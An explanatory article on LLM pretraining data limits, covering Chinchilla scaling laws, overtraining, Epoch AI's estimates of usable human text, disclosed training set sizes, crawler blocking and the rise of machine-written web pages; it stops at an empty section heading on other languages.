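# Why more data centres and chips may not make up for a limited supply of human-written text

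## Why does a language model need both computing power and text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Making one takes a very large amount of text and a very large amount of arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips in data centres. The supply of chips has grown much faster than the supply of human writing, and researchers disagree about whether more chips can make up for the limited supply of text.

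### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, uses the rule of thumb that a token is about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. Given some text, the formula calculates a probability for every token that might come next.

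In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model processes an enormous collection of text. At each token, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding, but pretraining uses most of the text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes pretraining a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words.

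Researchers measure progress by the loss, the average error in predicting text that the model did not train on. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is near zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent. Loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but models with lower loss tend to be more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that their models with lower loss also did better on question-answering tests.

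Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. To make a prediction, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains, which brings the total to six. With D for the number of tokens processed, this gives a formula that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) helped to make standard:

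C ≈ 6ND

For Meta's model, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is the figure Meta reports. If D, the amount of training text, cannot grow, a developer with more chips can only build a larger model or train it on the same text again.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, so smoothly that researchers can fit a formula to many small, cheap training runs and use it to forecast an expensive one. They call such a formula a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed this form:

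L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it. L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

- E is a floor. What came before rarely settles the next word completely, so even a perfect model would make errors.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a model that is too small to represent all the patterns in the language. It shrinks towards zero as N grows.
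- B/D^β is the penalty for too little text. It shrinks towards zero as D grows.

The penalties are added together and each depends on only one input, so a larger model does not reduce B/D^β, the penalty for limited text. Most of the argument for a text bottleneck follows from this.

The constants have a slightly embarrassing history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a chart in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants turned out to describe the data badly. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best ratio, when Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla itself on 20. Rounding was partly to blame, and so was a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected fit brings the ratio back to about 20:

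L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These exponents are small, so improvement is slow. Halving the text penalty takes nearly seven times as much text, and ten times as much text cuts it by 57 percent.

The same laboratory trained Gopher and later Chinchilla using about the same amount of compute, but divided it very differently between model size and training text. The loss figures below come from putting each model's size and token count into the corrected formula.

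| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 compared with Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by almost 0.06. The net difference looks tiny because most of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. The part of Chinchilla's loss above that floor is 14 percent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6 percent for Chinchilla and 60.0 percent for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. They acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

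### The square-root rule

Training is compute-optimal when it divides a fixed amount of compute between N and D so that the loss is as low as possible. To find that division, replace D in the law with C/(6N) and look for the value of N at which the loss stops falling. The condition is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, a model 1 percent larger and a dataset 1 percent larger would now lower the loss by the same amount, so there is nothing to gain by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for the two quantities gives

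N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted values of α and β are nearly equal, so model size and the amount of text should each grow with roughly the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens of text and 1.21 × 10^20 operations, while one with 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10^22 operations. The larger model needs about ten times as much text and a hundred times as many operations.

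*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N) stays nearly constant because the two grow together. The usual value is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats that number as a calibration from real training runs, which is sensible because it shifts with the data and the fit. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N². A run of 10^26 operations then needs a model of 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A run of 10^28 needs about 180 trillion tokens, or about 60% of Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text.

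The text needed grows roughly as the square root of compute, though estimates of the exponent vary. The three fitting methods of Hoffmann and colleagues gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, and the corrected fit gives 0.49. On these estimates, a hundredfold increase in compute requires between 9 and 12 times the text. The 2020 scaling paper put the exponent at 0.27, which would mean only about 3.5 times the text and make a shortage a much more distant worry. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which used one training schedule for runs of every length and so overstated the loss of short runs.

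The Chinchilla formula has limits too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival law and finds that the Chinchilla formula fits complete grids of experiments very well, explaining 99 percent or more of the variation. But on one such grid, its errors were two to three times the rival's when predicting results for models or datasets larger than those used in the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula also treats every token as new text, so it cannot describe a developer who has run out of new text and trains on the same text again.

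### Why firms use more text than the rule requires

Compute-optimal training aims for the best model a training budget can produce, without counting the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a firm with many customers needs much more computation if its model is large. Answering requests that total 10 trillion tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about as many as training Chinchilla took.

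The remedy is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, until it is as good as the larger one. For the 30-billion-parameter case, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text would match the quality with 28 percent fewer operations across training and use combined. The incentive to overtrain is stronger with newer methods in which a model makes several attempts at a problem, because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, and in their fits to 106 small models the best ratio of tokens to parameters rose far above 20.

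Developers have moved a long way in this direction. The figures in the table below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, Meta, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The DeepSeek models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the table counts only these active parameters because they determine the compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
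|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion active | 32 trillion | 2,460 |

Among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

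Overtraining uses up text sooner, but it also leaves room to increase compute without more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as the 20-to-1 rule gives for its compute. (The comparison is rough, since the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.) By the same rule, 33 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run with over thirty times the compute, if DeepSeek were willing to build and run a much larger model.

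### The argument that chips cannot replace text

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The quality of a language model depends both on compute, which pays for its size and training, and on the amount of text it learns from.
2. Human-written text is finite, and the stock of it grows slowly.
3. The compute available for training grows fast.
4. When the text is fixed, each further increase in compute improves the model by less.
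5. Nothing else supplies what new human text supplies.
6. So more chips and data centres cannot sustain progress by themselves.

Training datasets are growing much faster than the supply of text on the web. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. By the square-root rule, datasets should then grow about 2.2-fold a year. They have grown slightly faster, at 2.4-fold a year according to *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and 2.5-fold according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3 percent a year.

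Few people dispute that compute has grown quickly. There is also good evidence that a model's quality depends on text, if quality means loss in pretraining. But a model's usefulness depends on more than that loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a finished model by using more compute each time it answers, so a developer could make progress without any new text.

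The supply of human writing is also finite, though its size is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Under the square-root rule, ten times the text supports a hundred times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in less than three years, so even the highest estimate would delay a shortage by only that long compared with the lowest.

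The Chinchilla law implies that adding computing power brings shrinking returns when the amount of text is fixed, so the dispute is over how soon returns shrink and how much a better training method can delay this. Kim and colleagues combined several changes to the training method, using only 200 million tokens of text, and estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well. With their method, the loss still levels off, but at a lower value than with the standard method.

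The most contested premise is that nothing can replace new human text. Epoch AI, whose estimates did much to start the worry about a shortage, lists three possible ways around it: text written by models, learning from images and other kinds of data, and more efficient use of existing text. It expects this work to succeed. If any of these methods works well enough and on a large enough scale, the conclusion fails even if every other premise is true, because developers could then use chips to produce the missing text or to train models without it.

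## How much human-written text is there, and when would training use all of it?

Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues released in 2022 and rewrote in 2024. The figure covers public text by human writers, mostly web pages, and excludes private messages, pictures and anything a model wrote. No one appears to have fully re-estimated the stock since the 2024 version, so most predictions of when the text will run out depend on this one team's method.

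### Counting the web

The sum is a multiplication:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

A byte holds about one character of English. The number of pages is the hard part to estimate, because nobody has a complete list. Villalobos and colleagues worked from Google's index, the catalogue of pages that the search engine can return. They picked 100 words ranging from common to rare and measured how often each one occurs in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages. Then they searched Google for each word and recorded the number of results. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

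An estimate from any single word is noisy, so the team used all 100 words. The median estimate was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Tokens per byte are easier to measure. On a thousand RefinedWeb pages, three widely used tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) averaged 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. An English word with its space takes about 5.5 characters, so a token of 4.4 characters is 0.8 of a word, which is the usual rule of thumb. Tokens are shorter in other material. The tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, averages only 2.5 characters per token on program code. The full calculation gives 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, or about 2,000 tokens (8 kilobytes of plain text) per page.

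| Stock of raw text | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion tokens | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion tokens | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from, holds 75 billion distinct addresses, less than a third of the median estimate for Google's index. The figure for the whole web also includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as posts behind a login. The team estimated it by taking the amount of text that internet users produce in a reference year, scaling it to the number of people online in every other year, and adding up the years. For simplicity, they assumed that the average user's output stays constant over time.

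The estimate of usable text starts from the size of the indexed web, so any error in the page count changes the estimate in proportion. The team counted pages with Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results for a word as the ordinary search page does. If the lower counts are right, the stock of text is half as large as estimated. The method also assumes that English makes up about 45 percent of the web, as it does in Common Crawl, but one observatory of online languages puts the share at 20 percent. If the observatory is right, the index could be up to 2.25 times as large.

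### From raw text to usable text

Much of the text on the web is no use for training, including duplicates, advertising, spam and pages that software filled in from a template. DeepSeek, for example, removes batches of automatically generated and templated pages from its web data, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Villalobos and colleagues therefore assume that 10 to 40 percent of the raw text survives filtering, which leaves between 51 and 204 trillion tokens out of 510 trillion.

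The second adjustment goes the other way. Experiments from 2023 had shown that a model can read the same text several times and keep learning from it, so a developer can get more training out of a collection than its size suggests. The team multiplies the filtered text by up to 5 to reflect this. With middling values for both adjustments, the sum is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion

This is the effective stock, and Villalobos and colleagues give it a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

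The figure of 300 trillion tokens already counts reuse. It measures how many tokens a model could usefully read in training, including second and later readings of the same text. Multiplying it by four to get 1,200 trillion, because models can read text four times, would count repetition twice. The amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

If a developer reports all the tokens its model processed, including repeats, that total should be compared with a stock of 300 trillion. If it reports only unique tokens, the comparable stock is about 100 trillion, and the shortage is much closer than the 300 trillion figure suggests.

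### When one training run would need all of it

In the forecast, the stock is "fully used" in the year when a single model's training set becomes as large as the effective stock. From then on, datasets can grow only as fast as people write. Training leaves the text in place, and many developers can use the same pages. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to compare the situation to a gold rush that drains a finite resource, as Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 version, did when it came out (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*).

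To find that year, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand, one of which continues the historical trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. At that rate, training sets would grow from the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to 300 trillion near the end of 2027.

The other projection starts from compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule a model has N = D/20 parameters, and putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Turned round, that is

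D = √(20C/6)

so a forecast of training compute becomes a forecast of the text that the run needs. O'Brien gives the study's figure for compute growth as about fourfold a year, which by this formula doubles the text each year, somewhat slower than the historical trend.

The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues say there is enough text for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a size they expect developers to reach in 2028. The formula gives a lower limit of 2.7 × 10^28 operations for 300 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10^28 would need about 408 trillion. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gap between the two limits amounts to about five months, which is small compared with the forecast's six-year interval.

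A more serious problem with the formula is that its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not suit models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one such model, with about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Its developers treat 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to the Chinchilla optimum. At those ratios, the same compute requires 2.2 to 3.2 times as much text, so the stock runs short sooner.

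Overtraining has the same effect. If a developer uses k times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes, the text needed for a given amount of compute rises by a factor of √k, and the compute of the largest run that a fixed stock of text can support falls by a factor of k.

| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for the same compute | Largest run on 300 trillion tokens | Forecast year of full use |
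|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 1× | 2.7 × 10^28 operations | 2028 |
| 100 (5-fold overtraining) | 2.2× | 5.4 × 10^27 operations | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100-fold overtraining) | 10× | 2.7 × 10^26 operations | 2025 |

The 5-fold and 100-fold cases come from a small economic model of a developer that sells access to its system. The developer chooses N, D and a price per token, P, to maximise

profit = I(P − 2N) − 6ND

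I is the number of tokens that customers buy. Producing each one costs 2N operations, and training costs 6ND. Total compute for training and use is fixed. Demand rises with the quality of the model and falls with price:

I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

Here L is the part of the loss above the floor, r measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h measures how strongly they respond to price. The loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so r must exceed about 7 for a larger training run to increase profit. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy is close to the 20-to-1 rule. Raising h to 2 gives about 5-fold overtraining, because customers who care about price favour small, cheap models. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the best degree of overtraining grows with compute and reaches about 100-fold at 5 × 10^25 operations.

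Villalobos and colleagues guessed those values of r and h. They tried several and did not measure demand for any real product, so the model shows that 100-fold overtraining could pay, but not how likely it is. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering text. Developers who had to pay more for each extra trillion tokens would overtrain less, which would move the dates later again.

Researchers disagree about how much the date matters. Besiroglu told O'Brien that a developer short of data "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, said that "we don't necessarily need to train larger and larger models", because smaller ones trained for particular tasks can also be more skilled. Papernot's point concerns how much depends on the largest training runs and doesn't challenge the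 forecast itself.

### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version gave a much earlier date for high-quality text, which developers most wanted. It estimated that this text would run out in 2024, with a 90 percent interval ending in 2025, and that all other text would run out in 2032 or 2040, depending on the method.

In that version, quality depended on where the text came from. Books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, code and web pages that readers had recommended counted as high-quality, since each had passed some human filter. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in scientific papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. These sources made up 30 to 50 percent of the good training sets of the time. They assumed this share would hold and scaled up to a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11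 trillion tokens. The largest training sets already held 2 trillion words.

The weak point of the earlier estimate was its assumption that books, papers and code must always make up a third or a half of the training mixture. Under that assumption, a shortage of books also limits how much of the web a developer can use, however large the web is. In 2023, researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections did. That removed the limit and raised the estimate of high-quality text about 5-fold, according to Villalobos and colleagues. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another 2 to 5 times. Together, these changes raise the estimate from roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase to the new figure.

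The team's estimate of the raw text in Common Crawl hardly changed, from 120 trillion tokens (96 trillion words) in 2022 to 130 trillion in 2024. Almost all of the thirtyfold increase in the usable stock came from a new view of what developers can use. If the amount of text used in training grows 2.4-fold a year, it takes 3.9 years to use up a thirtyfold increase, about the time from 2024 to 2028.

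I would not take much comfort from the direction of that revision.

Another finding about which text is worth training on could again move the date by years, as easily earlier as later.

### Training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Enough time has passed to compare the forecast with what developers report. The table compares the sizes of disclosed training sets with the historical trend, which starts from Llama 3.1 and grows 2.4-fold a year. Most of the figures come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of models whose parameters anyone can download. The rest come from developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Motif 3* (2026), and from *Inkling* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison.

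| Model | Date | Training tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 37 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 trillion | 54 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 62 trillion |
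| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 84 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion | 84 trillion |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video | 90 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 97 trillion |

Training sets grew roughly in line with the trend until the spring of 2025. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 and 15.6 trillion a year later. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba increased its training set from 7 to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. Alibaba then doubled that to 36 trillion for Qwen3. Since then, the largest disclosed text collections have stopped growing. By the middle of 2026 they were well under half the size the trend predicts, and about a ninth of the effective stock.

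A shortage of good text could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary budgeting, since DeepSeek had already overtrained V4-Pro heavily and had little reason to collect more text. The forecast that training would use all human-written text by 2025 under 100-fold overtraining failed for a related reason. Developers did overtrain that heavily, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went past 100-fold, but they did it with small models, which need far less text in total.

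The totals are not strictly comparable. Motif 3's tokenizer fits more text into each token, and its developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other recent tokenizers. Developers also differ in which training stages they count as pretraining. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens cover three stages, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), while Microsoft AI reports 30 trillion for its main stage and another 3.55 trillion for a later one. Differences of 10 or 20 percent matter little here, since 20 percent is only two or three months of growth at the historical growth rate.

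Machine-written text is a bigger complication. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset, so the total is a poor guide to how much human writing it used. MAI-Thinking-1 is the clearest case because Microsoft AI used no text from language models in the main stage of pretraining and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. Its 30 trillion tokens of human material equal 15 to 59 percent of the 51 to 204 trillion distinct tokens that remain after filtering in the Villalobos estimate. The comparison is rough because Microsoft AI also used licensed material and books that may lie outside Google's index, and it does not report how many times it trained the model on each document. Still, one developer with an ordinary-sized training set may already be using a sizeable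 part of the good public text.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models, so the largest training sets may be missing from the table. To estimate how much of the supply of human-written text these models have used, outsiders would need those counts and would also need to know how much of the text was unique, how much of it people wrote, and how much came from private or licensed sources.

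Official disclosure forms reveal little about how much text companies train on. Thinking Machines Lab (2026), the company behind Inkling, filled in a public summary of its training content for the European market. The form offers three bands for the amount of text, and the top one is "More than 10 trillions tokens", so a dataset of 11 trillion tokens and one that uses the whole effective stock would fall in the same band. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, which confirms that the company generates and uses synthetic data but gives no amounts.

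For the developers that do report dataset sizes, the forecast can restart from 33 trillion tokens in June 2026. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, their training sets would reach 100 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027, 300 trillion around the end of 2028 and 1,000 trillion in the spring of 2030. If the training sets stay the size they have been since the spring of 2025, they will not reach even 100 trillion.

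## Is the supply of new human writing growing?

Those dates depend mainly on text that already exists, but people add to it every year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Little of that reaches the public web. If the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens and grows by at most 10 percent a year, it gains no more than about 51 trillion tokens in that year.

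### How fast the web grows

Villalobos and colleagues estimate growth at 0 to 10 percent a year. The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. Google's index showed no upward trend over about a decade, although people publish new pages every day. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since studies find that 2 to 16 percent of links stop working each year. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size, or have poor coverage of the non-Western countries where most new internet users live.

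Other measures point to slow growth. The number of internet users rises by 2 to 4 percent a year, Wikipedia's page count by 2.6 percent, and the text on an average page by 2 to 4 percent. Internet traffic grew by 24 percent in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so the team treats that figure as an upper limit.

Kim and colleagues cite Villalobos and colleagues for their 3 percent figure, so it is not an independent check. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) interprets Common Crawl's statistics as showing roughly linear growth, with a similar amount added each year. If so, the percentage growth rate falls as the web gets bigger.

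Kim and colleagues use a figure of fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute. At that rate, the amount of text needed for training doubles every year, while a stock of text growing at 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double. Once a developer is training on the whole stock, 3 percent more text supports only 6 percent more compute (1.03² = 1.06), and 10 percent more text supports 21 percent more compute.

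Until training sets are as large as the stock of human-written text, the stock's growth rate hardly matters. If the stock grows by 10 percent a year instead of staying at 300 trillion tokens, training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year take only about four months longer to match it.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site owner can ask crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt.

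Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, drew wide attention to how quickly owners were adding such requests. They looked at the best and most heavily used web sources in three cleaned training collections. Restrictions covered less than 3 percent of the tokens in 2023 and 20 to 33 percent a year later, according to a December 2024 feature in Nature.

Later surveys mostly count websites. For the largest, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt files from the million most visited sites. The table also includes results from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025); two commercial surveys, StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) and HasData's *AI crawler block index*; and *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by IPTC, a news-industry standards body.

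| Survey | Sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?* | Reputable news sites | over 50% |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?* | Misinformation sites | under 5% |
| StackFox | 7,636 top sites | 17% |
| HasData | Top 10,000 | 7.9% |
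| HasData | News publishers | 50.5% |
| IPTC | Sites it crawls | about 38% |

StackFox's and HasData's figures for popular sites differ by a factor of two, so small changes from one survey to the next mean little. The gap between publishers and other sites is much larger. Most small sites have no policy on AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82 percent of 569 startup websites named no AI crawler in robots.txt.

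Counting the sites that block crawlers understates the loss of good text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. By August 2025, domains had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20 percent of the sample's tokens collected before 2024. Among news outlets with a record of accurate reporting, 55 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 4 percent of the least accurate outlets.

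Even so, they found no fall in the educational quality of newer web collections. The share of text good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. A language model rated the text without regard to who wrote it, so fluent machine-written text may account for some of the rise.

Blocking crawlers with a robots.txt file mainly cuts off new writing, because developers keep the copies they already hold. It also works only if the crawler's operator complies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Network companies can also refuse a crawler's traffic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, reported that the share of sites GPTBot reached fell from 35 to 29 percent in a year as more customers blocked it. Developers can still buy access to some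 blocked text. The Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but refuse others.

The effect on the forecast is modest. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, multiplying the stock by k moves the date of full use by

ln k / ln 2.4 years

Losing 20 to 33 percent of the stock therefore brings the date forward by three to five and a half months.

### What chatbots have done to new writing

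News reports in September 2026 said that one in three new web pages showed signs of machine writing. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2021 to July 2026, and ran the text through a detector called Open Pangram. In the last snapshot, the detector flagged 10 percent of all pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35 percent.

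The pages counted as "new" here span more than three and a half years. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that those pages are not a random subset of the web.

The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, when almost none were AI-written. It agreed with its maker's commercial detector on 96 percent of pages, but most pages are plainly human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Their agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

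If f is the share of human pages that a detector wrongly flags and h is the share of machine-written pages it catches, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f)

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages. It estimates f from crawls made before 2022 and h from collections of text of known authorship. For August 2026, it estimates that AI wrote or edited text on 24 percent of all pages, including 33 percent of English-only pages and 17 percent of pages with no English. The estimate for pages with no English is less reliable because the detector caught only 36 percent of machine-written text in other languages, compared with about 72 percent in English.

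Pew's figure for English is 10 percent of all pages, while Visokay and colleagues' is 33 percent. Detector error explains little of the gap, since putting Pew's 10 percent into the formula, with f at 1 percent and h at 72 percent, gives 13 percent. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with less than 500 characters of text, which make up 42 percent of what Common Crawl captures. They seem to have used a more sensitive detector setting as well, since their detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022.

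If the higher estimates are right, purely human web writing may already be shrinking. Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, the share of pages without machine-written text fell from about 84 to 76 percent in the year to August 2026. The crawled web would have had to grow by about 11 percent that year to keep the number of those pages steady, which is just above the top of the Villalobos range. This calculation is rough because it counts pages instead of tokens and treats a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished as machine-written.

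Machine-written text has increased least on the best-known sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many important sites link to them, and found that the machine-written share was 12 percent in the top group and 27.5 percent in the bottom one. On .edu and .gov domains it was about 6 percent. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least-linked domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A developer could avoid much of the machine-written text by using only well-linked sites, but those hold only about 30 percent of pages.

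Chatbots also give people less reason to write in public. A programmer who asks ChatGPT for help no longer posts the question on Stack Overflow, so nobody posts an answer there. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to those sites.

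The loss is tiny when measured in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of Reddit, a much larger forum, contains about 0.6 trillion tokens. But question-and-answer sites contain worked solutions to new technical problems, and such solutions are hard to find elsewhere.

### Scarcity in other languages

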